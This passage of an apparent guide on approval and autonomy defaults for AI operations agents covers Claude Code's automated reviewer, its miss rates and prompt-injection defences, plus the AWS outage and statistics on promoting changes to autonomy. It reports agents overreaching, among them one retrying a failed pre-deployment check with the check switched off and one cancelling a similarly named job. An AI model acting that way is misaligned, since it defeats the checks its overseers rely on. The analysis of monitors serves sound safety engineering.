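| Change | What a rollback restores | What it can't restore |
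|---|---|---|
| Configuration edit | The old settings | Requests that failed in the meantime |
| Restart | A running copy | Work held only in the old copy's memory |
| Release rollback | The newer version | Records that the older version damaged |
| Opening a firewall | The closed rule | Secrecy of data that someone copied |
| Deleting a volume | Whatever the backups hold | Anything written since the last backup |
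| Email or payment | Nothing | The customer has read the email or lost the money |

For the last row, the agent can only compensate by issuing a correction or a refund. That is a new action with its own risks, because a wrong refund also costs money.

A delay can make some irreversible changes reversible. Railway waits 48 hours before destroying a deleted volume, which gives people time to object, whether an agent or an engineer requested the deletion. Automatic rollback offers no protection for changes that can't be delayed or replaced, so the team has to rely on checks before the change. The potential harm from these changes is often large enough to require a person's approval under the break-even formula.

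### Narya and its measured results

Bounded automation has a longer record than language-model agents. Levy, Yao and colleagues (2020), in *Predictive and Adaptive Failure Mitigation to Avert Production Cloud VM Interruptions*, describe Narya, a system that predicted which machines in Microsoft's Azure cloud were about to fail and acted before they did. It used experts' rules and machine-learning models trained on hardware and software signals, not a language model. Each physical machine runs several customers' virtual machines, so one failure can interrupt many customers.

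Narya chose from a short list of prepared plans. The mildest steered new virtual machines away from the suspect machine. The most thorough blocked new ones, moved running ones to healthy machines where possible, and sent the suspect machine for repair. Microsoft limited how many machines one rule could block in a cluster at once, so that a faulty rule couldn't use up the spare capacity. Microsoft could also set a minimum and a maximum probability for each plan, which kept the system from dropping a plan or relying on a single one after a few unusual results.

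To find the best plan for a given warning sign, Narya assigned machines to plans at random and counted how many virtual machines were interrupted afterwards. For some warning signs, it instead gradually favoured the plans with fewer interruptions while still trying the others. Narya went into production in June 2019. In March 2020, interruptions from the hardware failures it targeted were about 26% lower than under Microsoft's earlier fixed policy. Levy and colleagues estimate that always choosing the best plan would have reduced them by 35%.

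The experiments also tested a "soft reboot", which restarts a machine's operating system while preserving its virtual machines, as a response to a certain disk fault. The engineers thought it might help, but it failed on all 51 machines where Narya tried it because they didn't meet the conditions for it.

About a fifth of Narya's predictions were false alarms. These were tolerable because its usual action, moving a virtual machine to another host, normally causes only a brief pause. An operations agent that chose the wrong database to restart a fifth of the time would do much more harm.

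The random assignment makes the 26% stronger evidence than a year-over-year comparison. But the experiment compared Narya with an earlier automatic policy, not with engineers who approved each action, so the figure measures the benefit of choosing better actions rather than the effect of removing human approval.

Microsoft later built Narya's methods into a larger system, which began operating in 2024. Ozturk, Boyd and colleagues report in *Azure's shift-left solution for preventing workload downtime* that it reduced reboots by more than a further 36%, but they don't describe the comparison behind that number. When the system can't move a virtual machine by itself, it notifies the customer and gives them a deadline for moving it.

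### Claude Code's automated reviewer

Rules and limits have to anticipate each kind of mistake, whereas an automated reviewer can judge an action that nobody wrote a rule for. In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent may read and search files without review. It may also edit files in its project without review, because version control can restore them. A model that Anthropic calls a classifier reviews most other actions, including shell commands.

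The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations, which could lead the classifier to a bad decision, and the results of earlier commands, which could contain a prompt injection. A separate check looks for planted instructions in those results and warns the agent if it finds any.

This protection leaves the classifier with less information. If the agent asks to delete "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found the name in a query or invented it.

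The classifier works in two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the second stage reviews the same information and reasons step by step before deciding. The table shows the error rates that Anthropic published in March 2026.

| | Ordinary actions blocked (of 10,000) | Real overreaching actions missed (of 52) | Artificial data-theft attempts missed (of 1,000) |
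|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Adding the second stage cuts false alarms to about a twentieth but more than doubles the misses. That tradeoff makes sense for a coding agent, which may run hundreds of commands a day. An operations team whose agent makes 40 changes a week might prefer the first stage alone. If the same rates held, the first stage would stop three or four harmless changes a week, few enough for an engineer to review each one. The rates come from coding at Anthropic, so the team would have to measure its own.

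The 17% is about nine of the 52 overreaching actions. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the sample excludes overreach that nobody noticed, which the classifier may be worse at spotting. In the later comparison with 1,053 testers, the automated reviewer missed 11% of the dangerous commands, but those were planted and clearly dangerous.

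In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as approved by the user. For instance, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request) hasn't agreed to a forced overwrite of the shared code history.

This weakness matters more in operations, where an alert often starts the agent and there may be no user message to check its actions against. The team has to write down in advance what the agent may do, such as restart one copy of the checkout service when pages take longer than two seconds. Auto mode's default rules also block production deployments and changes to shared resources, so an operations team would have to make exceptions for the changes it wants to automate.

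When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach without trying to get around the decision. A false alarm therefore usually leads to only one retry. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode stops the agent and prompts the user to step in. If the agent is running unattended, the process ends. An operations team that copied this design would need to have it page the on-call engineer, or the incident could continue with nobody working on it.

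The blocked actions in Anthropic's incident log resemble mistakes an operations agent could make. One agent, asked to "cancel my job", chose the job with the most similar name, which might have belonged to someone else. Another failed a pre-deployment check and retried with the check switched off. Auto mode also blocked a mass process kill across about two thousand pods. A limit on how many pods an agent may affect at once could also stop such an action, without relying on a model's judgement.

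### When the agent and the reviewer make the same mistake

A second check helps less if it fails on the same cases as the first. Suppose 2% of an agent's proposals are harmful and a reviewer misses 17% of harmful actions in general. If their errors were unrelated, 0.34% of proposals would be harmful and get through. If the reviewer missed 60% of this agent's harmful proposals, the rate would be 1.2%, more than three times as high.

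Auto mode's classifier is a Claude model, so it may misjudge some of the same actions as the agent. Anthropic's 52 cases partly account for this because they were real mistakes by Claude. Testing a reviewer on the agent's own past errors is better than testing it only on artificial examples, which could miss the problem.

An agent and its reviewer can also miss the same problem because neither has the deciding fact. For the checkout rollback, a classifier like auto mode's would receive a request to fix slow pages and a command to restore version 41. Both look sensible whether or not version 42 changed the database layout. Using a different company's model as the reviewer wouldn't help, because it would receive the same request and command. A simple program that looks up the release's migration records would supply the missing fact.

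Zhao and colleagues list shared error among the main risks of systems with several agents. The warning sign is agreement without independent evidence. They recommend different kinds of checks, a reviewer assigned to look for contrary evidence, and fixed software rules. In one system they audited, several agents discuss a fault and vote on its cause. They judge that voting reduces shared error but doesn't remove it.

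### The October 2025 AWS outage

Unattended automation can fail badly even when it doesn't use AI. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes an outage in the Northern Virginia region that began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October 2025 and lasted until the following afternoon. The outage started in the software that manages the internet addresses of DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services depend on.

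One program, the Planner, regularly writes a plan that lists the machines to which traffic should go. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, put the plans into effect. They run independently in separate locations, so that the failure of one doesn't stop the others. The outage resulted from an unlucky sequence:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the current one and began to apply it, but ran into unusually long delays.
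2. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor applied one of them.
3. The slow Enactor then overwrote the newer plan with its old one. Its check had been correct when it ran but was now out of date.
4. The second Enactor started its routine clean-up, found a very old plan and deleted it. That plan was now the active one.

The deletion left DynamoDB's main address in the region empty, so nothing could make a new connection through it. It also left the records in a state that no Enactor could repair. Running three Enactors didn't help, because all three had the same defect.

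The recovery set off further failures, and people had to intervene in each. The times below are for 20 October unless marked otherwise.

| Began | What went wrong | What engineers did |
|---|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m., 19 October | DynamoDB's address record was empty | Found the cause by 12:38 a.m. and restored the record by 2:25 a.m. |
| 2:25 a.m. | The system that manages AWS's servers had so much catching up to do that its tasks expired before it could finish them | Limited incoming work and restarted selected machines from 4:14 a.m. |
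| 5:30 a.m. | Health checks failed on working equipment, and automatic failover removed it from service | Switched off automatic failover at 9:36 a.m. |

The engineers had no established procedure for the server-management failure and tried several remedies before one worked. Some of their internal tools had also stopped working, and they had to repair those before continuing. A team with an autonomous agent should make sure that its emergency tools don't depend on the systems the agent can change.

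The failed health checks show that an automatic safeguard can worsen an outage, which is a risk for automatic rollback too. New servers were entering service before their network settings had reached them, so the checks alternated between failing and passing. Each failure took equipment out of service, although much of it worked. The extra load slowed the checks, which triggered more failovers. Switching off automatic failover brought the capacity back.

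AWS disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the defect and add protection against incorrect plans. It also announced a limit on how much capacity one load balancer, which distributes traffic among servers, can remove during an automatic failover.

An operations agent could repeat the Enactor's mistake if a slow command delays its rollback. It should rerun its checks immediately before making the change, as an approval gate should after a wait. Any clean-up should not delete something that is in use, however old it looks.

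### How strong the published evidence is

Zhao and colleagues audited 22 language-model systems in their November 2026 survey. They graded the evidence for each system by how it was tested, regardless of what its designers intended it to do.

| Grade | Type of evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | A design without a test | Left out of the audit |
| E1 | A benchmark or injected faults | STRATUS |
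| E2 | Past production incidents, examined afterwards | Advice on more than 40,000 Microsoft incidents |
| E3 | A deployment or a user study | Nissist, tried by 20 on-call engineers |
| E4 | A controlled comparison in production that measures recovery and harm | Narya |

Of the 22 systems, 14 only give advice and six investigate with read-only access. The other two, STRATUS and Nissist, can make changes. Nissist, a Microsoft research system that follows troubleshooting guides, carries out the steps its software supports and leaves the rest to engineers. Its user study covered five incidents and did not examine rollback. Neither system has E4 evidence. The only E4 result Zhao and colleagues found was for Narya, which isn't a language-model system. They attribute the strength of its evidence to its narrow set of actions and safety conditions.

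Twelve of the 22 systems have E3 evidence, but most of it concerns advice or investigation. An E3 grade means that people use a system, but it doesn't establish that outages became shorter or less harmful. Malik's report on Azure's network describes five-minute repairs in production, but it would fall short of E4 because it also lacks a controlled comparison.

The audit found no system tested in approval-gated mode, where an agent carries out a change after a person approves it. The published evidence on these systems therefore can't show whether approval or automatic controls produce better results. A vendor's benchmark score is E1 evidence, and its customer list is at most E3. A buyer who wants to know whether autonomous changes shorten outages without causing new ones will have to ask for a controlled comparison or run one.

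## Choosing the default mode

The default mode is the one that applies when nobody has chosen another. Vendors ship each tool with a default, and a team can set its own during configuration. Two products can offer the same three modes and behave very differently if one starts in approval-gated mode and the other in autonomous mode.

The default also covers cases nobody foresaw. Suppose the online shop's team requires approval for rollbacks and deletions, then gives the agent a tool for editing the shop's web addresses but writes no rule for it. If unlisted actions need approval, an engineer must approve the first edit. Otherwise, an edit could send customers to the wrong page before the team knows what the tool can do.

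### How often people change defaults

*Do users change their settings?* (Spool, 2011) describes an experiment from the early days of personal computers in which several hundred people sent in their settings files for Microsoft Word. Fewer than 5% had changed any of the 150 or more settings. Automatic saving was off by default, so it stayed off for nearly everyone. In interviews, people said they assumed Microsoft had a reason for turning it off. In fact, a programmer had filled the default settings file with zeros as a placeholder, zero meant "off", and nobody ever told him the real defaults.

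More recent evidence comes from home routers. Ye, de Carné de Carnavalet and colleagues surveyed 392 people for *Understanding Home Router Configuration Habits & Attitudes* (2025), and 60.6% said they mostly accept default settings. The researchers estimate that 91% of respondents' routers run on defaults, assuming that technicians who install routers leave the settings alone. Stahie's *Think Home Wi-Fi Is Safe?* (2025) reports a survey of 3,242 broadband users in which 47% had never changed their router's default settings.

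The two figures differ partly because surveys use different definitions of changing a default. In the survey by Ye and colleagues, about 94% of people who set up their own router had changed the Wi-Fi password, a change that routers often prompt for during set-up. A vendor could similarly require each customer to choose a steering mode before the agent starts.

Users can also keep a default that suits almost none of them. According to MSPoweruser's *Researchers prove Microsoft does not care for Windows Home users*, a 2019 study found that the default hours during which Windows 10 avoids automatic updates did not suit 97% of its subjects. Most home users didn't know about the setting, and those who did were unlikely to change it.

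Engineers may be more likely to change defaults. Programmers and designers in Spool's experiment, unlike other participants, had often changed more than 40% of the settings. But in the router survey, about a third of respondents with an IT background said they accept the defaults to get started quickly and will change them later if necessary, compared with 11% to 15% of other respondents. An operations team that installs an agent during a busy week could easily accept the defaults for the same reason.

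### The case for approval by default

A newly installed agent has no track record on the team's own systems, and benchmark scores are no substitute for one. Requiring approval by default lets the team build that record while a person has a chance to stop each mistake.

Too much caution is also easier to correct than too little. Suppose approval adds ten minutes to each of ten incidents in the first month, and each minute of delay costs $50. The team loses $5,000 and can change the setting if the delay proves unnecessary. If the team starts in autonomous mode instead and the agent destroys the only copy of some customer records, changing the setting won't restore them. Preventing one $500,000 loss would cover the cost of more than eight years of those delays.

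This argument depends on the team returning to the setting. People tend to leave defaults alone, so the team is likely never to return, in which case it pays the $5,000 every month. A team that chooses approval because it lacks evidence should therefore set a date to review the evidence.

Approval also makes a named person answerable for each change. In autonomous mode, responsibility falls on whoever chose the mode, but if the team kept the vendor's default, nobody on the team may have made that choice. Recording who approved a change is still a weak safeguard if the approver had no way to judge it from the request.

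Anthropic followed similar reasoning when it first released Claude Code, which by default required approval for every file edit and shell command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (March 2026) describes that default as deliberately conservative, with the drawback that users couldn't start a large task and walk away.

### When users switch approval off

Any approval gate causes delay and can cause approval fatigue. If the default requires approval for everything, users who tire of trivial requests may switch off the important ones too.

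Anthropic's data from June 2026, when manual approval was still the default, suggest that many users were skipping at least some approval prompts. Among active command-line users, 49.5% had written an allow rule for shell commands, which lets matching commands run without a prompt. That share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

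An allow rule that permits a single test command is sensible because it removes a pointless prompt and leaves the others in place. But 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed a tool such as Python to run any program, which Anthropic considers practically equivalent to allowing any shell command. About half of the people who wrote rules gave up most of the protection if these are percentages of rule-writers, and almost all of them did if they are percentages of all users.

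The 25% figure is a share of sessions, not of people. If a tenth of users always bypassed the checks and ran three times as many sessions as everyone else, they would account for a quarter of all sessions. Some may also have worked in isolated containers, where a mistake can do little damage. A sandbox that isolates the agent's tools offered users a safer way to avoid prompts, but Anthropic acknowledges that it takes more upkeep because users must configure each new capability.

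Bypassing lowers the overall catch rate. If reviewers catch a share c of the harmful changes they see, and a share s of the work bypasses them, the default catches

(1 − s) × c

of all harmful changes, assuming that harm is equally common in both groups. With a catch rate of 70% and a quarter of the work bypassing review, the result is 52.5%.

A less strict default can catch more harmful changes if it leads people to bypass review less often. Suppose that people bypass review for 40% of the work when every change requires approval, but only 5% when approval is required just for risky changes, which include 80% of the harmful ones. If reviewers catch half of the harmful changes they see either way, the strict default catches 0.6 × 50% = 30% of harmful changes and the selective one catches 0.95 × 0.8 × 50% = 38%. These numbers are invented, but a team can replace them with its own.

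Engineers, at least, are probably also more likely to change a default that requires approval than one that allows autonomous execution. Every approval prompt reminds them that they could turn approvals off, while those using an autonomous agent have little reason to think about the setting until something breaks.

Claude Code's figures describe developers who can usually change their own settings. An operations team can prevent bypassing by putting the approval gate outside the agent and withholding the credentials needed to get around it. Engineers who find the gate too slow may then make changes by hand, so the team should watch for that.

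### Claude Code's new default

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic changed the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. These sessions now start in auto mode, which uses an automated reviewer instead of asking the user to approve actions. Users who had already chosen another default kept it, although some received a one-time offer to switch. Defaults set by an organisation's administrators also stayed in place.

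In *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code*, Vonk (2026) writes that he chose to switch to auto mode in June. He sees the new default as different from his own choice because it also applies to people who have never considered which mode to use.

Enterprise customers, API users and people using Claude Code through other cloud providers kept manual approval at first. Anthropic planned to switch them within about a month, but in late September its guide *Choose a permission mode* still listed manual as their starting mode. A later version of the guide drops this distinction. From Claude Code 2.1.283, auto mode is the built-in starting mode for interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor, though settings can change it.

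Anthropic also extended the default beyond Claude Code. In October it announced that new sessions in most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from the following week. On 4 November, it made automated review the default for built-in tools in agents created through its set-up assistant for Managed Agents. Users can opt out by telling the assistant to let the tools run without asking for approval, so automated review is the more cautious choice there.

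Some sessions still start in manual mode. Since 16 October, these have included scripted sessions that don't specify a mode and run through third-party providers, with telemetry off, or on a fresh installation. Since 6 November, when Anthropic's server can't review an action, Claude Code on some installations asks the user or denies the action instead of relying on a second, built-in reviewer. An operations tool needs a similar rule for when its automated reviewer is unavailable.

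Users may be able to switch away from their organisation's default mode. According to the September guide, an administrator can make terminal sessions start in manual mode, but users can still switch to auto mode unless the administrator disables it. A shared project file cannot start a Claude Code session in auto mode or with checks bypassed. An operations team should likewise prevent the agent, and anyone who can edit its working files, from loosening the default.

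### Effects on harm and output

Anthropic compared the two modes using sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. They came from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data for training and analysis. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was, from 0 to 10 (deleting rows from a production database scored 7), and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

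Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm of at least that severity that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Manual approval also did worse at every other severity level Anthropic tested. These percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they don't show how common serious harm was across all sessions. The table gives an invented example in which the published percentages hold but auto mode does slightly worse overall.

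| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Flagged sessions with serious unrequested harm | 63 (6.3%) | 72 (2.4%) |
| Share of all sessions | 0.063% | 0.072% |

If the safety systems had flagged the same share of sessions in both modes, auto mode would come out ahead. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged or graded in each mode. The difference could easily be due to chance if it graded 100 sessions per mode, but that would be unlikely if it graded 1,000.

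The users and their tasks may also have differed. Auto mode was still optional in May and June, so people who chose it may have had more experience or worked on less critical systems. They may also have given the agent longer and riskier tasks, which would make the lower harm rate more impressive. Some manual sessions may have included actions that ran under broad allow rules without review.

Grading by a model adds another possible bias. If the grader misses the same kinds of harm as auto mode's reviewer, auto mode will look safer than it was. People could check a random sample of the grades without knowing which mode each session used.

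The result is consistent with the experiment in which testers caught far fewer dangerous commands than the automated reviewer did. It is a reason to doubt that manual approval was the safer default for coding, but it can't show how much harm the new default prevents.

In a separate evaluation of prompt injection by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attacks succeeded against Claude Code in auto mode. Even with permission checks bypassed, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the latest Claude models, so most of the resistance came from the models. Automated review helped OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, more, cutting the success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%. OpenAI released a newer version of its reviewer soon afterwards. The evaluation did not include manual approval, so it can't show whether replacing that default made users safer.

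Anthropic also reports that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans shipped about 25% more pull requests. Fewer interruptions could explain this, but its adopters may already have been the most active users, or they may have split their work into smaller pull requests. More output can also increase the burden on reviewers, as happened at the company that He and colleagues studied.

A vendor could get stronger evidence by first switching the default mode for a random half of eligible accounts, then comparing all sessions from the two halves. It should count harm and completed work for every account assigned to each default, including those whose users later changed the mode, because dropping those accounts would bring back the selection problem.

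Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes production changes themselves. Many of the changes an operations agent makes are of this kind, so Claude Code's new default is a poor reason to let the agent make them without human approval.

### Four defaults for an operations tool

An operations team or its vendor can reasonably choose among four defaults, depending on the system and the people available.

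| Default | What the agent does | Defensible for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advise only | Investigates and recommends changes | A new tool, or a system where most mistakes are hard to undo | People have to make every repair |
| Approve every write | Asks before any change | A team with few requests and someone available to answer them | Delay and bypassing as requests increase |
| Approve by risk | Makes listed low-risk changes and asks about the rest | A production team that has sorted its changes and has someone on call | A wrong or outdated risk label |
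| Act within limits | Makes permitted changes and refuses or escalates the rest | Test systems, or services with spare copies and tested rollback | Harm that the limits and health checks miss |

Advise-only mode suits a hospital that is trying an agent on its patient-record system, where a wrong change could be dangerous and the agent has no track record. The team should give the agent read-only credentials so that it can't make changes even if someone switches the mode. The team should also watch how engineers use the recommendations, because an engineer who pastes the agent's commands into a terminal without reading them takes the same risk as one who approves them without looking, but without the gate's checks.

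Approving every write is reasonable while there are few requests. At five minutes each, ten requests a week take 50 minutes, while 200 take nearly 17 hours. If faults can't wait, the team also needs someone available at all hours to review requests.

Requiring human approval is the easiest default for a vendor to defend when it knows nothing about the customer's system. A restart that is safe for a service with ten copies could cause an outage for one with a single copy. During set-up, the vendor can ask the customer to list routine changes that don't need approval. Unlisted changes would still need it.

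Approving by risk is the best default for most production teams once they have labelled their changes by risk, but they have to keep the labels up to date. If developers start storing customers' baskets in the memory of each copy of a service, the same restart command is no longer low-risk, because it erases those baskets.

Acting within limits is easiest to justify for a staging system that engineers can rebuild. It can also suit a production service with plenty of spare copies, good health checks and a tested rollback. It would be a poor default for a customer database, where a rollback may not restore lost records.

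An operations team also needs a rule for actions outside the limits. Claude Code's "dontAsk" mode lets pre-approved tools run and denies almost anything that would otherwise prompt the user. Anthropic recommends it for locked-down scripts and automated tests. The team could use a similar rule at night, but should page an engineer if it needs the denied action to end an outage.

One company may need several of these defaults. The online shop could require approval based on risk for checkout changes, let the agent act within limits in staging, and have it only advise on the payment database. The shop should also block changes it never wants the agent to make. In Claude Code, "deny" rules do this, and they apply even when a user bypasses the permission checks.

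### What vendors should disclose

A vendor should list the starting mode for every way an agent can start, since one product may have several defaults. Azure SRE Agent has different defaults for response plans and new agents, and Claude Code's starting mode has depended on the plan, provider and version. The vendor should also state which settings override the default and who can change them.

Vendors should announce changes to defaults before they take effect. *Claude Code* (Alders, 2026) describes a release from 1 July 2026 that let the agent continue without direction if the user didn't respond to a request for input within 60 seconds. The documentation described this only afterwards. A user who had tested an earlier version might have walked away believing the agent would wait. In an operations tool, an undisclosed change like this could let the agent proceed without approval when the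 time runs out.

A mode's behavior can also change while its name stays the same. According to Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.182 to v2.1.183 Major Updates* (2026), a June release made auto mode block "terraform destroy", a command that tears down infrastructure, unless the user had explicitly requested it. This made auto mode safer, but teams that had tested it a week earlier had checked a different set of protections. Vendors should record such changes by version so that customers know when to repeat their tests.

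Customers also need to know why the vendor chose the default and how well it works. The vendor should publish how many customers keep it, how many loosen or bypass it, and how often changes cause harm in each mode. It should calculate harm rates out of all changes of a given type and report wrongly blocked changes alongside them.

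## Moving a type of change from approval to autonomy and back

A team that starts by requiring approval needs a way to decide when to stop requiring it for a type of change, and when to require it again. Each decision should cover one narrow type of change on one service, such as restarting a single copy of the checkout service when it runs low on memory, because a good record on restarts is little evidence that the tool will edit firewall rules well.

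In their 2026 survey, Zhao and colleagues propose an adoption path that starts with past incidents and gives the agent more authority as evidence builds up. The table divides this path into six steps and adds rules for when to stop.

| Step | What to record | What stops progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Replay past incidents | Diagnosis, exact fix, evidence, cost, time, and how often the agent declines to answer | The agent does no better than fixed rules, or its evidence doesn't support its answers |
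| 2. Shadow run on live incidents | Each proposal, what the engineer did instead, and how the incident ended | A proposal that would have done serious harm, or too few cases of the type |
| 3. Approval for every change | Edits, rejections, rollbacks, and the outcome of each approved change | Serious harm, or a low catch rate on seeded test proposals |
| 4. One type runs alone | Every change and its outcome, and how often a limit or health check stopped it | More failures than the team agreed to accept beforehand |
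| 5. Widen | The same, separately for each new service, time of day or type | Conditions that the existing record doesn't cover |
| 6. Withdraw | The versions of the model, tools and service behind each change | Autonomy returns only after the agent repeats the earlier steps |

Zhao and colleagues advise starting with a repair that is frequent, reversible and easy to check automatically. Frequency matters because a team can't quickly build up a record for a repair it needs only twice a year. Narya, Microsoft's system for handling failing machines, fits this advice, with a short list of repairs and nine experiments in production.

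### Replaying past incidents

In a replay, the team gives the agent the records of an old incident and compares its answer with what engineers eventually found. The agent should get only the records that existed at the time, because it can look up the answer if its knowledge base contains the review that engineers wrote afterwards.

The scoring needs to be strict, because a team that scored only whether the agent named the right service would think it much better than it is. On OpenRCA 2.0, a benchmark that Zhao and colleagues cite, accuracy was 76% for naming the right service, 61.5% for also tracing a verified path from cause to symptom, and 20.7% for finding the complete set of causes.

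According to Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues in *AI in SRE*, Google's reliability engineers count a fix as correct only if it exactly matches the right answer, including the program and version, so "roll back" alone gets no credit. Google repeats the test every night on a changing set of recent incidents.

Google gets the right answers by asking on-call engineers to accept, edit or reject a suggested description of the fix when they declare an incident under control. A smaller team could do the same in a minute per incident. But a tired engineer may accept a wrong description as easily as a wrong proposal, so someone should check a sample of the descriptions later.

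### The shadow run

In a shadow run, the agent investigates live alerts with read-only credentials, and the team records and scores what the agent would have done. The engineer should choose her own fix before she sees the agent's. Otherwise, their agreement may only mean that she followed the agent's advice.

Hiding every proposal deprives the team of useful advice during the trial. A compromise is to show the proposals in a random half of incidents, which also lets the team measure how much the advice helps. Google ran this kind of experiment with suggested causes of incidents, and Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that the suggestions reduced the average time to mitigate an incident by 10%.

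A proposal can differ from the engineer's fix and still be right, so the team should record whether each one was the same, different but sound, or harmful. This can be hard to judge. If the engineer rolled back the checkout release and the agent proposed restarting a server, nobody saw what the restart would have done. The shadow run also can't test how the agent behaves after its own first attempt fails.

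### Why approvals are not enough

Once the agent starts making approved changes, the team can see their effects. Microsoft advises Azure SRE Agent customers to start in Review mode, watch the recommendations for two to four weeks, and switch the patterns they consistently approve to Autonomous. This advice is easy to follow, but it treats approval as evidence that a proposal was right.

Suppose 5% of an agent's proposals are harmful and reviewers catch 14% of those, about the rate of Anthropic's testers. If reviewers never reject a good proposal, the chance that they approve 70 proposals in a row is

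(1 − 0.05 × 0.14)⁷⁰ ≈ 61%

The pattern would probably look "consistently approved", even though the agent would have made three or four harmful proposals on average. With a 70% catch rate, the chance that it looks consistently approved falls to 8%.

In *The Digital Apprentice*, Weber and Taneja (2026) require the share of an agent's outputs that a person corrects to be low and falling before the agent can be promoted. They warn that a low share may mean either that the agent is competent or that the reviewer has stopped checking, and they recommend testing reviewers with seeded mistakes. Their rule also wrongly excludes an agent that has never needed correcting, because it requires a lower share than three review periods earlier and the share can't fall below zero.

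The team should score the outcome of every approved change. Someone other than the approver should check whether the fault went away, whether it would have gone away without the change, and whether the change damaged anything else. That person should check again a week later, because people may not notice damage such as corrupted orders right away.

Harmless but unnecessary changes need their own count, because they can reveal a poor diagnosis before it leads to a harmful change. Malik (2026), in *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale*, reports that Azure's network agents took unneeded action in under 5% of cases, with no effect visible to customers. His criteria for promotion are the rate of unneeded or incorrect actions, the success rate, incident resolution time, the number of automatic rollbacks, and how often people override the agent. An agent has to meet all five thresholds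 for a minimum period, so fast repairs can't make up for frequent rollbacks.

### How many clean cases are enough

If each change of a given type has the same probability p of doing harm, independently of the others, the chance that n changes in a row do no harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n harmless changes, the 95% upper bound on the harm rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. At any higher rate, n harmless changes in a row would happen less than one time in 20.

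To find the bound, set (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and take natural logarithms of both sides, which gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

The table applies this to an agent that makes five proposals a day.

| Clean cases | Time needed | Harm rates ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 2 weeks | Above about 4% |
| 140 | 4 weeks | Above about 2% |
| 300 | 2 months | Above about 1% |
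| 3,000 | 20 months | Above about 0.1% |

Microsoft's two to four weeks would give this team 70 to 140 cases of one type of change only if every proposal were of that type. If one proposal in ten is a rollback, two weeks would produce seven rollbacks. Even if none of them caused harm, that result would be consistent with a harm rate as high as 35%.

The bound is also much weaker if the team counts approvals instead of outcomes, because seventy approvals in a row limit only the rate of harmful proposals that reviewers notice. If reviewers catch 14% of harmful proposals, those approvals rule out only harm rates above about 30%, while 70 scored outcomes rule out rates above 4%.

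The more harm a type of change can do, the lower its harm rate must be before it can run without approval. In the break-even examples for common changes, requiring approval for a rollback with an unchanged database layout stops being worthwhile once the harm rate is below about 20%, and 14 clean cases are enough to show that. For a deletion outside an outage, the break-even rate is 0.004%, and it would take 75,000 clean cases to show that the rate is below that. A trial of two to four weeks may be long enough to let some rollbacks run without approval, but no realistic trial would be long enough for deletions.

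A few complications can make a record look better than it is:

- The cases may not be independent. If the same memory leak triggers the same restart every night for a month, the team has 30 cases but has learned little more than it would from one.
- The weeks may have been quiet. A trial in early November won't show how the agent behaves during the shop's Christmas sale.
- The team may start counting again after each failure. An agent that does harm 4% of the time will still produce a clean run of 70 eventually, after an average of about 410 cases, or 12 weeks at five a day. The count should include every case since the team last changed the agent.

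One harmful change doesn't have to end the trial if the harm was minor, but it raises the number of cases needed. The bound becomes about 4.7/n after one harmful change and 6.3/n after two, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 4,700 cases if one change was harmful.

Short tests have the same weakness in other parts of operations. *Breaking hypothesis testing for failure rates* (2020) puts the interruption rate of Azure's virtual machines at about 10 per 100 machine-years. At that rate, a test lasting 100 machine-days would produce about 0.03 interruptions on average. Even if new software made interruptions ten times as common, the test would usually not produce any.

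Replacing the model also limits how much evidence a team can collect. If a new model arrives every six months, five cases a day gives about 900 per model, which can rule out only rates above 0.33%. A team that needs a rate below 0.1% can't show that from its own live record in that time. It would do better to limit the harm each mistake can cause, for example by letting the agent restart only one copy at a time.

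### Letting one type run alone

A person should make the decision to promote a type of change, and the team should record who it was. Zhao and colleagues list six questions for that review, which an operations team could put as follows:

1. Which systems, and which period of time, does the evidence for each of the agent's claims come from?
2. Which tools can the agent use?
3. Which of those tools can change something?
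4. How does the agent show that it is unsure, or decline to answer?
5. What confirms that a repair worked, and what triggers a rollback?
6. Has anyone tested the agent with as much authority as it is about to get?

The last question prevents a team from justifying autonomous changes with replay results, which show whether the agent finds the right fix but not whether it can carry the fix out safely.

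*HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that combine people and AI, also recommends waiting at least three work cycles before the first promotion, five before the second and eight before the third, with no critical errors in the period. These minimums are a reasonable guard against promoting too early, but a cycle may contain two cases or 200, so the team also needs a minimum number of cases.

The first autonomous changes should run during working hours, when an engineer can watch and step in. The team can also keep sending a random half of eligible incidents for approval. Comparing the two halves would measure how autonomy affects repair times on the team's own systems, which the published studies of language-model agents don't show. A few dozen incidents may be enough to detect a ten-minute difference in repair time, but detecting a difference in rare harm would take far more.

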